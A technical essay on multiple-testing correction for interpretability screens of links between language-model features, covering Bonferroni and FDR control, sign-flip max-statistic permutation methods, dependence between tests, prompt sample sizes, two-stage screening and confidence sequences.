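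The claim a researcher wants to make usually determines which tests belong in the family. The family should include every test whose false rejection would make the claim wrong, and every test the researcher would have reported instead if it had come out significant. If readers are meant to trust every arrow in a diagram, the family is all candidate links, but if the question is about one target chosen in advance, it is only the candidate links into that target. The researcher has to fix the family before seeing the p-values, because someone who picks the most striking target out of 1,000 has in effect searched all of them.

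A study can also make both kinds of claim by dividing α between them. If half of α goes to the 1,000 links into a chosen target and half to the full million, the required z-score for links into that target would be 4.21.

### What interpretability studies have corrected over

Most corrections in interpretability cover components or features. *The Anxiety of Influence* corrects across 144 attention heads, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi correct across the features of one layer. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) also tests features, for relevance to a given task, but controls the false discovery rate.

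A paper may also report a Bonferroni correction that does not cover the links in its network. Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, drew networks of 64 SAE features from GPT-2 Medium, with 226 to 260 links for each of three datasets. The abstract reports "p < 0.0001 after Bonferroni correction". That correction covers three comparisons between their method and alternatives, on a score for how well each method picks out influential features, and does not cover the links.

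Meherab and colleagues obtained the links by predicting each feature from the others with a linear formula and penalising large weights. The strength of the penalty largely determines how many links remain. When they made it five times as strong, fewer than 50 were left. Even the ablations behind the score take place in the fitted formula, not in GPT-2. Testing every ordered pair of features in all three datasets would have required a family of 12,096 tests and a significance level of about 0.000004 for each test.

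*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) treats its interventions on attention heads as one family of tests. These heads register a false statement even when the model sycophantically agrees with it. Pandey applied three interventions to the heads in each of six models, and 14 of the 18 tests remained significant after an FDR correction. Holm's procedure would have kept 12, based on the published values. The study also traces 275 edges between heads in one model, but the corrected family does not include them.

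No published study appears to have applied a family-wise correction to every candidate link between a model's features, although an appendix may contain one. *The Tangled Web They Weave* comes close by correcting separately for each group size. Kendiukhov ablated 120 features, which had about 5.1 million candidate links, and selected among those links by the size and consistency of the effect, without correcting for multiple tests.

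A cut-off on effect size can still be strict, but the error rate it implies depends on the sample size. Kendiukhov required a standardised effect d above 0.5, measured on 200 cells. If d is the mean change divided by its standard deviation across cells, and the cells are independent, this corresponds to a t-statistic of at least 7.1. A Bonferroni correction over all 5.1 million candidates would require about 6.0. But the same effect measured on 20 cells, the number in Kendiukhov's exhaustive screen, would give a t-statistic of 2.2.

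Wang's map of GPT-2 Small, which uses only the model's weights, contains something very close to a network-wide threshold for links between neurons. For 623 million pairs of neurons, Wang measured how closely the direction in which one neuron writes aligns with the direction in which a later neuron reads, using the absolute cosine of the angle between them, which runs from 0 to 1. If the directions were random, the largest value among all the pairs would exceed 0.231 only 5% of the time, so reporting only pairs above 0.231 would give an FWER of about 5% over the whole set. For links between attention heads, Wang used an FDR correction and selected 1,051 of 28,512 candidates.

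Wang found 78,861 neuron pairs with an alignment above 0.23 and called the 2,066 with an alignment of at least 0.5 "wires". The wires would easily pass a Bonferroni correction over every pair of neurons. That rules out chance alignment but does not establish that one neuron affects the other when the model runs. Wang notes that SAE features could be included in the same kind of map and leaves this to future work.

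## Tests that depend on one another

The Bonferroni correction remains valid however the tests depend on one another, but it can be far stricter than necessary when many of them tend to make the same error on the same sample. Tests of links within one model often make the same errors because they usually share prompts.

### Why tests of feature links are related

If a researcher tested every link on its own random set of prompts, the tests would be independent, even for two identical features, because the choice of prompts is the only source of randomness. With shared prompts, one unusual text can shift thousands of estimated effects at once. How closely two tests then agree depends on the features:

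- One ablation run serves many targets. If feature A is unusually active on a prompt, this affects the measured change in all 1,000 later features.
- An SAE may contain near-duplicate features, with almost the same direction. Testing the link from A to B and the link from a near-copy of A to B is then almost the same test. (Copies can also hide each other's effects, which is a problem with the measurement and not with the correction.)
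- Features that fire together produce their effects on the same prompts, so their estimates rise and fall together.
- Two links may share a downstream path. If A reaches both B and C through one attention head, anything that alters the head's behaviour on a prompt alters both effects.

Drawing new prompts for each ablated feature removes part of this dependence. In the running example, the number of ablation runs stays at 100,000, but the number of ordinary runs needed for comparison rises from 100 to 100,000, which roughly doubles the computation. Tests of links out of different features are then independent, so a link that appears for both A and its near-copy counts as a replication. Tests of links out of the same feature remain dependent.

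### An extreme case

Suppose that no link is real and the million tests consist of 10,000 independent groups of 100 identical tests. Ten copies of one feature and ten copies of another would produce such a group, since there are 100 links between them. Only 10,000 separate chances of error exist, so at the Bonferroni level

FWER = 1 − (1 − 0.00000005)^10,000 ≈ 0.0005.

This is a hundredth of the 5% target. Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011) give the general rule in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*. When m tests form B independent groups of identical tests, the correction has an actual level of αB/m.

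The expected number of false links is still 0.05, because one screen in 2,000 contains false links and that screen contains 100 of them. A researcher could easily mistake such a cluster for a dense module in which every link confirms the others, although all 100 links result from the same sampling accident.

Correcting for 10,000 tests would be enough to control the FWER here and would lower the required z-score from 5.45 to 4.56. A real link with an expected z-score of 5 would then have a 67% chance of passing instead of 33%. However, the expected number of false links would rise from 0.05 to 5, because one screen in 20 would contain 100 of them. The Bonferroni correction is therefore much too strict for a researcher who only wants to limit the chance of any error, but not for one who follows Gordon and colleagues in limiting the expected number of false links.

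The Bonferroni correction can be loosened much less for similar tests than for identical ones. The table gives the results for 10,000 independent groups of 100 tests with normally distributed statistics and no real links.

| Correlation within a group | FWER at z = 5.45 | Average number of false links when there are any | z-score that gives a 5% FWER | Expected false links at that z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
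| 0 | 4.9% | 1 | 5.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 1.2% | 4 | 5.17 | 0.23 |
| 1 (identical tests) | 0.05% | 100 | 4.56 | 5 |

Even a correlation of 0.9 lowers the required z-score by less than 0.3. When one of two correlated normal statistics passes a threshold by chance, the other is less likely to pass too if the threshold is high. At a correlation of 0.9, the other passes about 59% of the time when the threshold is 1.96, but only about 20% of the time when it is 5.45. A million-link screen uses a high threshold, so the correction is only slightly stricter than necessary unless many links are nearly exact copies.

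### Counting effective tests

Geneticists have the same problem, because neighbouring genetic variants tend to be inherited together. One response is to estimate an "effective number" of independent tests and divide α by that instead of by m. *Establishing an adjusted p-value threshold to control the family-wide type 1 error* (Duggal, Gillanders and colleagues, 2008) proposed counting one test for each block of linked variants, plus one for each variant outside the blocks. *Accounting for multiple comparisons in a genome-wide association study (GWAS)* (Johnson, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) compared seven such adjustments on 700,078 variants from 1,514 people. Some of the adjustments count blocks, some use principal components, and others resample the data.

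*Genetic Determinants of Telomere Length in African American Youth* reduced the number of tests it corrected for from 7,519,176 to 431,896 by dropping variants from the count that their neighbours predicted too well. Dividing 0.05 by the smaller number gives a threshold of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, or a z-score of about 5.30 instead of 5.80. But the study still tested all 7.5 million variants, and at this threshold the union bound over all of them guarantees only that the FWER is at most 87%. The FWER stays near 5% only if the dropped variants add almost no errors. This is doubtful, because a variant could be dropped when its neighbours explained just over 20% of its variation.

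Other estimates use the eigenvalues of the matrix of correlations between the tests, which show how the variation is spread over independent directions. Cinar and Viechtbauer describe several. One is

m_eff = 1 + (m − 1)(1 − Var(λ)/m),

where Var(λ) is the variance of the m eigenvalues. If the tests are independent, every eigenvalue is 1 and the formula gives m. If they are all identical, it gives 1. Another estimate adds up a contribution from each eigenvalue: its fractional part, plus 1 if the eigenvalue is at least 1.

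These formulas can give very different results. The 10,000 groups of identical tests have 10,000 eigenvalues of 100, and the rest are zero. For this case, the variance formula gives about 999,900 effective tests, while the sum over eigenvalues gives the correct 10,000. But the sum is too low when the correlation within each group is 0.9. It gives 11 tests per group, or 110,000 in all, although each group behaves like more than 20 independent tests at such strict thresholds. Using 110,000 therefore gives an FWER of about 9% instead of 5%.

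Estimating the correlations from few prompts causes a worse problem. With 100 prompts, the estimated matrix has at most 99 eigenvalues above zero, and each adds less than 2 to the sum. The researcher would therefore find fewer than 198 effective tests among a million links, even if all the links were independent. Geneticists avoid much of this problem by working with one gene or a short stretch of the genome at a time, but features have no natural order by which to divide them in the same way.

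A safer way to shrink the family of tests is to merge near-duplicate features before testing, identifying them by their directions or with a separate set of prompts. The researcher then runs one test for each link between two groups of features, and a Bonferroni correction for the number of these links keeps its full guarantee. The conclusions apply to the groups, not to their individual members.

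### The max-statistic method

Peter Westfall and Stanley Young published a method in 1993 that estimates the dependence between tests from the data. It sets the threshold from the largest test statistic likely to appear anywhere in the screen if no link existed. Novelli and colleagues apply this idea to the candidate links into one target, but it can also cover a whole network.

For ablation effects, the researcher can simulate data with no links by flipping signs. If a link is absent and its effects are symmetric around zero, a change of +0.03 on some prompt was as likely as a change of −0.03, so reversing the sign gives an equally likely dataset. R. A. Fisher proposed this test for a single hypothesis in 1935 and, as Hemerik recounts, applied it to Charles Darwin's measurements of 15 pairs of maize plants. The differences within those pairs have 32,768 possible sign patterns.

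For a million links and 100 prompts, the procedure is as follows:

1. Store the measured effects in a table with one row per prompt and one column per link.
2. Compute the t-statistic of each column and ignore its sign.
3. Toss a coin for each prompt. If it lands tails, reverse the sign of the prompt's entire row, so that all million effects change sign together.
4. Recompute every t-statistic and record only the largest absolute value.
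5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are 999 recorded values, and add the largest value from the original data as the thousandth.
6. Sort the 1,000 values and take the 950th as the threshold. Report each link whose original absolute t-statistic is above it.

Flipping whole rows preserves the dependence between links. Two identical columns have the same t-statistic after every flip, so the second one never raises the maximum. In the extreme case above, the threshold would fall to about 4.56 given enough prompts, and the researcher would not need to know which links were copies. If the researcher flipped each column separately, the threshold would return to roughly the Bonferroni level.

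The method also has a step-down version, analogous to Holm's extension of the Bonferroni correction. The researcher removes the reported links from the table, recalculates the maxima for the remaining links using the same sign patterns, and repeats this until no more links pass. As with Holm's procedure, this gains little when only a small share of the candidate links are real.

The sign flips act on stored effects, so they don't require running the model again. With 1,000 sign patterns, 100 prompts and a million links, the main calculation takes about 100 billion multiplications, which a graphics processor can finish in seconds. The researcher can avoid holding the whole table in memory by fixing the 1,000 sign patterns in advance, processing one ablated feature at a time and keeping a running maximum for each pattern.

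### Why 1,000 resamples can suffice

Computing a separate resampled p-value for each link would require far more resamples. With B resamples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/B, so reaching the Bonferroni level of 5 × 10⁻⁸ takes at least 20 million. The max-statistic method estimates only one quantity, the 95th percentile of the maximum. About 50 of the 1,000 recorded maxima lie above that percentile, whether the screen has ten links or a million.

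Hemerik's textbook gives an example with five car models and ten possible associations between fuel economy and other properties. The data allow only 120 permutations, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 1/60. The Bonferroni correction multiplies this by ten, giving 0.17, so no association can be significant at α = 0.1. The max-statistic method finds two associations using the same 120 permutations.

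The threshold still varies a little with the random flips. For any one set of 1,000, the chance of exceeding it under the null hypothesis is typically within about 0.7 percentage points of 5%. Romano and Wolf (2005), in *Exact and Approximate Stepdown Methods for Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, show that these variations do not break the guarantee. If the original data count as one of the B datasets, the p-value

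p = (1 + number of resampled maxima at least as large as the observed one) / B

is valid for any B, averaged over the random choice of flips. Using more resamples makes the result more reproducible and slightly more powerful. It doesn't make an invalid test valid.

### What the method assumes

The sign-flip test requires the prompts to be independent. Suppose the 100 prompts are ten texts with ten near-copies of each. The standard deviation of the average effect between samples is then about 3.2 times what the sign flips imply, so a t-statistic of 5.45 should be only about 1.7. The Bonferroni correction has the same weakness if its p-values are calculated as if the prompts were independent.

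Flipping one sign for each group of related prompts solves this problem. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (2026) uses this approach for clustered data, and *Sign-Flipping Score Tests for Fixed Effects in Multivariate Clustered Data* (2026) shows that applying the same sign to every outcome preserves the correlations between outcomes. But the approach needs many groups. Five prompt templates give only 32 sign patterns, and reversing all five signs leaves every absolute t-statistic unchanged. The smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, so the researcher can never report a link at the 5% level, no matter how many prompts each template has.

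The effects of absent links must also be jointly symmetric around zero, which is a stronger condition than averaging zero. Features cannot take negative values in a standard SAE, so an ablation might often lower a target slightly and occasionally raise it a lot. Suppose it lowers the target by 1 on 90% of prompts and raises it by 9 on the other 10%, so that the true average is zero. With 100 prompts, there is a 0.03% chance that at most one prompt shows the rise, and the t-statistic is then −9 or lower. Among a million such links, about 320 would have a t-statistic this extreme. The threshold from sign flipping cannot exceed about 7.3 in absolute value, so sign flipping would falsely report these links, as would Bonferroni-corrected t-tests.

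*Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions* (2019) proves that a sign-flipping test becomes exact as the sample grows, even for very skewed data. But that result covers a single test, and screening a million links depends on much rarer events. In the example, doubling the number of prompts to 200 would still leave about 40 false links above the highest possible threshold. The simulations in *Permutation-based multiple testing when fitting many generalized linear models* (2024) are more encouraging. For logistic models, a standardised version of the test with 2,000 random flips generally stayed close to the intended error rate at the strict levels needed for many tests, while the likelihood-ratio test produced too many false positives.

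Westfall and Young also assumed subset pivotality, which means that the joint distribution of the test statistics for absent links is the same whether or not the other links exist. Without this assumption, the simulated data may give the wrong distribution for those statistics, because the simulated data contain no links while the real model contains some. *Significant subgraph mining for neural network inference with multiple comparisons correction*, which deals with networks in neuroscience, notes that without this assumption the Westfall–Young method guarantees only weak control in general.

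This condition is easy to meet for ablation effects. The test of each link uses only that link's column, and the sign flips leave the joint distribution of the absent links' effects unchanged if those effects are symmetric. Real links can only raise the maximum, which makes the threshold stricter. Hemerik's proof of strong control uses this argument.

The condition fails when a researcher measures links by correlation, as Balcells and colleagues did. Romano and Wolf explain why with three variables. Suppose variable 1 is unrelated to variables 2 and 3, but variables 2 and 3 are correlated with each other. The estimated correlations of variable 1 with each of the other two are then correlated to the same degree as variables 2 and 3. The link between variables 2 and 3 therefore changes how the tests of the two absent links depend on each other. *Multiple Testing and Error Control in Gaussian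 Graphical Model Selection* rules out using the Westfall–Young method on correlations for this reason.

Romano and Wolf's own method requires neither subset pivotality nor symmetry. The researcher draws prompts at random with replacement, keeping each prompt's full row of effects, and recalculates all the estimates. Subtracting the original estimates leaves only sampling error, and the researcher records the largest absolute difference. *New metrics for multiple testing with correlated outcomes* explains that this subtraction restores the null hypothesis after resampling, whereas Westfall and Young's version imposes it beforehand. Romano and Wolf's guarantee is only approximate and improves as the number of prompts grows with the number of tests held fixed, so it is hard to know how well the method would work with a million links and 100 prompts.

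### How much power the method gains

Romano and Wolf compared their step-down method with Holm's procedure in simulations with 40 tests, 100 observations and a target FWER of 5%. The error rates below come from simulations with no real effects, and the last two columns come from simulations in which 20 of the 40 effects were real.

| Correlation between variables | FWER, Holm | FWER, Romano–Wolf | Real effects found, Holm | Real effects found, Romano–Wolf |
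|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1% | 4.8% | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 4.9% | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 6.7 | 12.0 |

The new method found almost twice as many real effects at a correlation of 0.9, but had no advantage when the variables were independent. Holm's FWER of 6.1% in the first row does not contradict its guarantee, because Romano and Wolf calculated its p-values from the normal distribution, which makes them slightly too small for 100 observations. This error would be much more serious at the thresholds for a million links.

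Meinshausen and colleagues tested larger families of 100 to 10,000 tests, with ten real effects and two groups of 50 observations. With 1,000 permutations, the Westfall–Young method had 20% to 250% more power than Holm's procedure, and the gains were largest when there were many tests and high correlations. They also proved that if the tests form many small independent blocks and few effects are real, essentially no single threshold looser than Westfall–Young's can control the FWER as the number of tests grows. Feature links may not form independent blocks, because the link from A to B is related both to other links out of A and to other links into B.

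Similar gains can occur in real networks. In *Joint Multiple Testing Procedures for Graphical Model Selection*, Gilbert, van der Laan and Dudoit point out that tests of links between genes are correlated. They found more links in data from the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* when they used the joint distribution of the tests.

### A comparison on correlation networks

Achard, Borgnat and Gannaz (2020), in *Asymptotic control of FWER under Gaussian assumption*, compared four FWER procedures on whole simulated networks. Each network had 26 nodes in two communities of 13, with a 60% chance of a link between nodes in the same community and a 1% to 40% chance between communities. Linked nodes had a correlation of either 0.1 or 0.2. Each network required 325 tests, and each setting had 10,000 simulated datasets.

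The procedures were Bonferroni, Šidák, the Romano–Wolf bootstrap with 100 resamples, and a parametric max-statistic method, which estimates the correlations between the tests and draws 1,000 sets of normally distributed statistics with those correlations. The table shows the percentage of real links that each procedure found in the densest networks, with a correlation of 0.2 and the ordinary sample correlation as the test statistic.

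| Procedure | 300 observations, basic | 300 observations, step-down | 500 observations, basic | 500 observations, step-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 37.0 | 39.2 | 76.2 | 80.0 |
| Šidák | 37.3 | 39.4 | 76.4 | 80.2 |
| Romano–Wolf bootstrap | 40.0 | 39.9 | 78.6 | 78.6 |
| Parametric max-statistic | 40.5 | 42.2 | 78.7 | 81.3 |

The number of observations mattered far more than the procedure. With 100 observations, every procedure found less than 4% of the real links. The max-statistic methods gained little because the tests were only weakly related. The estimates for two absent links that share a node have a correlation of at most 0.2 here, by the reasoning in Romano and Wolf's example.

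The error rates depended mainly on the test statistic. When real correlations were 0.1, the FWER stayed well below 5% in every case. When they were 0.2, the ordinary sample correlation kept the FWER under control even in small samples. A statistic based on Student's t-distribution did so only with 200 or more observations, and a statistic that estimates the variance separately for each pair failed with 200 or fewer. These failures came from treating the statistics as normally distributed, so no correction using the same p-values could have prevented them. The Romano–Wolf bootstrap controlled the FWER for every statistic and sample size.

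The error rate of the step-down version of the parametric method sometimes exceeded 5%, which Achard and colleagues attribute to unstable estimates of its threshold. They therefore preferred the step-down Šidák procedure, which is fast and nearly as powerful. The sign-flipping method is better protected against this problem because it counts the original data among the resamples.

Achard and colleagues then applied the step-down Šidák procedure to brain scans of 11 rats, testing 1,275 pairs of regions in each. In the seven living rats, it found 201 to 595 links per rat. The other four rats were dead, so any link in their brains had to be false, and the procedure found 4, 1, 0 and 2. With a 5% FWER, false links in three out of four rats would be very unlikely. These false links were between regions very close to each other, where the scanner creates correlations. The correlations in the data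 were real, so a stricter correction for multiple tests would have been the wrong remedy.

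## What a very strict threshold demands of the data

In simulations by Achard and colleagues, the number of observations affected the results far more than the choice of correction did. The same is true of ablation screens. A researcher can calculate in advance how many prompts a given threshold requires.

### The number of prompts

Suppose ablating feature A changes feature B by an average of δ standard deviations. With n prompts, the expected z-score is δ√n, and the observed one varies around it with a standard deviation of 1. The link passes with a probability of 80% if the expected z-score lies 0.84 above the threshold z, which gives

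n = ((z + 0.84) / δ)².

To detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, the researcher needs about 785 prompts at the 0.05 level and about 3,960 at 5 × 10⁻⁸. The last column of the table gives the smallest effect that 500 prompts would detect 80% of the time.

| Family | Links | Required z-score | Prompts for an effect of 0.1 | Smallest effect with 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link | 1 | 1.96 | 785 | 0.13 |
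| All links into one target | 1,000 | 4.06 | 2,400 | 0.22 |
| Two layers of 1,000 features | 1 million | 5.45 | 3,960 | 0.28 |
| Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents | 1.07 billion | 6.58 | 5,510 | 0.33 |
| All pairs of 28 such layers | 406 billion | 7.41 | 6,820 | 0.37 |

The number of prompts needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of links tested, because the tail of the normal distribution shrinks so quickly that a small rise in the threshold is enough to account for many more tests. *The cost of large numbers of hypothesis tests* (Lazzeroni and Ray, 2012) gives a rule of thumb for 80% power: m tests require about 1 + 0.68 log₁₀ m times the sample of a single test. Going from one test to ten takes 70% more data, but going from one million to ten million takes only 13% more.

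A researcher who doesn't collect more prompts to meet the stricter threshold will miss almost all weak links. With 785 prompts, a link whose mean effect is 0.1 standard deviations has a 0.4% chance of passing the million-link threshold. A strong link whose mean effect is twice its standard deviation, like those Méloux and colleagues measured, needs only about two dozen prompts if its effects are normally distributed.

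Current intervention studies usually have too few prompts to find weak links in a full screen. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which intervenes on individual neurons in four families of language models, lists sample sizes from 50 to 598. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) generally uses 100 pairs of prompts per setting. These samples may be large enough to test a few components chosen in advance, but at the million-link threshold, a screen with 598 prompts would detect only effects above about 0.26 standard deviations. More prompts may be hard to find. The vision-language study keeps a pair only if the model answers both prompts correctly, so the model's accuracy limits the sample size.

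### The number of model runs

Since one ablation run covers all 1,000 targets, each prompt takes 1,000 ablation runs and one ordinary run for comparison. The full screen takes 3.96 million ablation runs with 3,960 prompts, compared with 785,000 with 785 prompts. For two dictionaries of 32,768 latents each, the table's 5,510 prompts would take about 181 million.

The researcher can skip the ablation run on any prompt where the source feature is inactive, since ablating it there changes nothing. This saves computation but doesn't reduce the number of prompts needed. If a feature fires on 1% of prompts and its effect on those is 0.1 standard deviations, the researcher still needs about 3,960 prompts on which it fires, and must search about 396,000 to find them. The search takes fairly little computation, because one ordinary run per prompt shows which features are active.

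### Accuracy in the far tail

These calculations assume that a t-statistic beyond 5.45 really has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁸ when there is no link. Sample averages are approximately normal, but the approximation is much worse in the far tail than near the centre. Fan, Hall and Yao, in *To how many simultaneous hypothesis tests...*, use a formula for the size of the error. If the effects have skewness κ, the true probability of a t-statistic above x is approximately the normal probability multiplied by

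exp(−κx³ / (3√n)).

The sign in the exponent reverses for the lower tail. Since x is cubed, the error grows rapidly as the threshold rises.

The skewed effects described earlier, which lower the target by 1 on 90% of prompts and raise it by 9 on the rest, have a skewness of about 2.7. With 3,960 prompts, the two-sided p-value is accurate to within 1% at a threshold of 1.96. At a threshold of 5.45, the true probability is about five times the nominal one, so a million absent links of this kind would produce about 0.25 false links instead of 0.05. By the same formula, reducing the error at 5.45 to 10% would take about 105,000 prompts. Sparse features make the problem worse, because the effective sample size is roughly the number of prompts on which the source feature fires.

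Fan and colleagues prove that p-values from the normal or t-distribution remain accurate as long as the logarithm of the number of tests grows more slowly than n^(1/3), where n is the number of observations. For bounded data, bootstrap p-values remain accurate when the logarithm grows almost as fast as n^(1/2). In their simulations of gene data with 6 to 50 observations and up to 6,000 tests, normal p-values were too inaccurate to be useful. The bootstrap was more accurate than the t-distribution with 20 or 50 observations and less accurate with six.

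### The resolution of resampling

Resampling avoids assuming normality, but without the max-statistic method, a link needs about 20 million resamples to reach a p-value of 5 × 10⁻⁸. Even then, it passes only if no resampled statistic is as extreme as the original. The vision-language study used 10,000 shuffles, which is enough for a Bonferroni correction over its 119 tests but not over more than about 500.

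A valid resampled p-value is never zero, because it counts the original data among the resamples. Some software leaves the original data out, so it only estimates the p-value and can return zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, calculate that with 30,000 genes, 1,000 permutations and no real effects, about 30 genes get a p-value of exactly zero. These remain significant under any correction, because zero times any number is zero. A million absent links tested the same way would produce about 1,000 such results. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) also recommends the exact p-value over the estimate whenever possible.

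Another shortcut is to fit a curve to the most extreme resampled statistics and extrapolate. With 1,000 permutations, *eQTLMAPT*, a program for genetic data, obtained p-values down to about 10⁻⁸ this way, compared with 10⁻³ from counting. But p-values that small are accurate only if the curve holds far beyond the resampled data. *Faster permutation inference in brain imaging* found that with too few permutations, uncorrected p-values from such fits were too large in the tail if the fit included the original statistic and invalid if it did not.

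More resamples cannot help if the source feature A fires too rarely. Flipping the sign of a zero has no effect, so only the k prompts on which A fires count. As in the earlier example with five prompt templates, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2^k, which is 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ for k = 25 and 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ for k = 26. A feature that fires on fewer than 26 sampled prompts therefore cannot pass, however large its effects are. A t-test over a large sample of mostly inactive prompts has a similar limit, because its statistic cannot go much above √k. The feature must fire on about 30 prompts for the statistic to reach 5.45.

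### Screening on one set of prompts and testing on another

A researcher can reduce the number of tests by using one set of prompts to choose promising links and a fresh set to test them. *Two-Stage Testing in a high dimensional setting* (2024) explains that the correction then needs to cover only the tests performed on the chosen links. If 500 links are chosen, the Bonferroni level is 0.05/500, or 0.0001, and detecting an effect of 0.1 with 80% power takes about 2,240 fresh prompts. The researcher may choose the links in any way, including by eye, as long as the choice does not use the fresh prompts.

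This guarantee disappears if the researcher tests the survivors on the prompts that selected them. Suppose none of the million links is real and the researcher keeps the 500 with the largest t-statistics. About 100 of the million will have p-values of 0.0001 or less by chance, and all 100 will be among the 500 kept. A researcher who tests again on the same prompts would report all 100, whereas the expected number of false links on fresh prompts is 0.05. *A knockoff filter for high-dimensional selective inference* (2016) warns that in regression, too, an irrelevant variable that passes the screen is more likely than usual to become a false positive on the same data. Near-copies of a prompt must also stay in the same set, or the second set will not be fresh.

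Bourgon, Gentleman and Huber (2010), in *Independent filtering increases detection power for high-throughput experiments*, show that filtering and testing on the same data preserves each test's error rate if, for true null hypotheses, the filter's value is independent of the test statistic. On gene data from 79 leukaemia patients, they removed the genes that varied least across all patients, ignoring patient group. This raised the number of discoveries by up to 50%. Filtering by average level instead reduced the number of discoveries once it removed more than a quarter of the genes.

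A similar filter for ablation effects could use the average squared change in B. This is safe if an absent link's effects are symmetric around zero, because their sizes then give no information about their signs, and the sign-flip test depends only on the signs once the sizes are known. Filtering by the average change would not be safe, since that is what the test measures. The researcher can also drop source features that fire on fewer than 26 prompts, but the benefit is small, since dropping half of the million links reduces the required number of prompts by only about 4%.

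Chains of links offer another way to use the same data twice. A chain from A through B to the output requires both links to be real. Xu and Chan (2026), in *Two-stage Adaptive Testing of Large-scale Mediation Hypotheses*, screen such chains by the smaller of the two p-values, p₁, and test the survivors with

1 − (1 − p₂)/(1 − p₁),

where p₂ is the larger one. In large samples, this value is independent of p₁, so it needs no further adjustment for the screen. The method assumes that the two original p-values are independent. That holds in Xu and Chan's regression models, but it might not hold for ablations on shared prompts.

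### What a screen misses

A link that fails the screen is never tested, so the power of the whole procedure is the probability that a real link passes both stages. Suppose the researcher ablates every source feature on 500 prompts and keeps the 500 strongest links. If few links are real, the cut-off is a z-score of about 3.48, and a link with an effect of 0.1 has an 11% chance of passing it. If the test that follows has 80% power, the overall chance of finding the link is about 9%.

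Raising the chance of passing the screen to 90% would take about 2,270 prompts. With the 2,240 for the test, the total would be about 4,510, more than the 3,960 needed to test every link once, and the overall power would be 72% instead of 80%. The number of prompts needed grows only logarithmically with the size of the family, so it rarely makes sense to use half of them to shrink the family. A separate screen is useful mainly when it takes much less computation than the test.

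Attribution patching can provide such a screen. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, rank components by the gradient estimate and then verify the highest-ranked ones with activation patching. This can save an enormous amount of computation when measuring effects on the output, because a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch. It saves little for links between 1,000 sources and 1,000 targets, but a lot when each target's backward pass covers sources in many earlier layers.

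Verification corrects overestimates, but it cannot recover a component that the researcher never patches. Kramár and colleagues describe two ways in which the gradient misses real effects:

- **Saturation.** If an attention weight is already close to 0 or 1, a small change hardly moves it and the gradient is almost zero. A full patch may still change it greatly. Recalculating the attention weights exactly fixes this for less computation than two forward passes.
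- **Cancellation.** A component may affect the output directly and also through later layers, with effects of opposite sign. If they nearly cancel, a small error in one can make the estimated total far too small. Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass with one layer's gradient removed each time and average the absolute estimates.

The screen also misses links between SAE features when ablating one would switch on another that is inactive. An inactive feature lies on the flat part of the ReLU, so its gradient is exactly zero. Zhang and Wang's proposed correction, which adds a second-order term to the estimate, doesn't help because the curvature is zero too. Screening on the feature's value before the ReLU would avoid this.

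Kramár and colleagues also estimate how large a missed effect could be. They patch random subsets of the unverified components. For each component, they compare the average result for subsets that contain it with the average for subsets that don't, and test the hypothesis that its effect is at least some size θ. If the data reject this hypothesis for every component, no missed effect is likely to be that large. This conclusion needs no Bonferroni correction, because it requires every test to reject. It assumes that the effects of patching several components roughly add up and are not too skewed.

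### Repeated looks and Certified Interventional Fidelity

The calculations so far assume that the number of prompts is fixed in advance. If a researcher instead checks the results after every batch and stops once a link passes, each check is another opportunity for a false link to pass by chance. The union bound is enough to control this error if the researcher plans the number of checks in advance. Checking a million links four times counts as four million tests, which raises the required number of prompts by about 8%.

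Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, developed a method for researchers who want to look at any time. It applies to scores between 0 and 1, such as the share of a model's normal behaviour that returns when a patch restores certain components. Values outside this range are cut off at 0 or 1. For a number of runs fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of half-width ε with confidence 1 − δ if

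n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

This holds for any distribution of scores in the range, including skewed ones. To allow unlimited looks, Asiaee assigns an error probability of 6δ/(π²n²) to the look after n runs. These probabilities add up to δ over all n, so the union bound gives a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, all contain the true average.

Asiaee's simplest option for scanning K components is the Bonferroni correction, which gives each component an error probability of δ/K. The table shows the number of runs per component required for a half-width of 0.05 and 95% confidence.

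| Method | One component | A million components |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, n fixed in advance | 738 | 3,501 |
| Hoeffding, unlimited looks | about 4,170 | about 7,150 |

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the scores, so it is very inefficient for sparse effects. Suppose the change in B has a range of 1, a standard deviation of 0.05 and a mean of 0.005, so the effect is again 0.1 standard deviations. With a million links, an interval with a half-width of 0.005 would require about 350,000 prompts.

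Asiaee's other bound adapts to the variance through a series of bets. For each possible average m, the researcher starts with capital of 1 and multiplies it after each run by 1 + λ(score − m), choosing λ before seeing the score. If m is the true average, the capital has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ, so the researcher can rule out m if it does.

Asiaee tested both bounds on circuits in GPT-2 Small that complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A 13-head circuit recovered an estimated 97% of the normal behaviour. The betting bound needed 102 samples to establish an average recovery of at least 90%, and the Hoeffding bound needed 1,875. To establish at least 95%, the betting bound needed 357 samples, while the Hoeffding bound could not establish it within the limit of 2,000. Even for a three-head circuit, the betting bound established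 at least 90% recovery after 110 samples.

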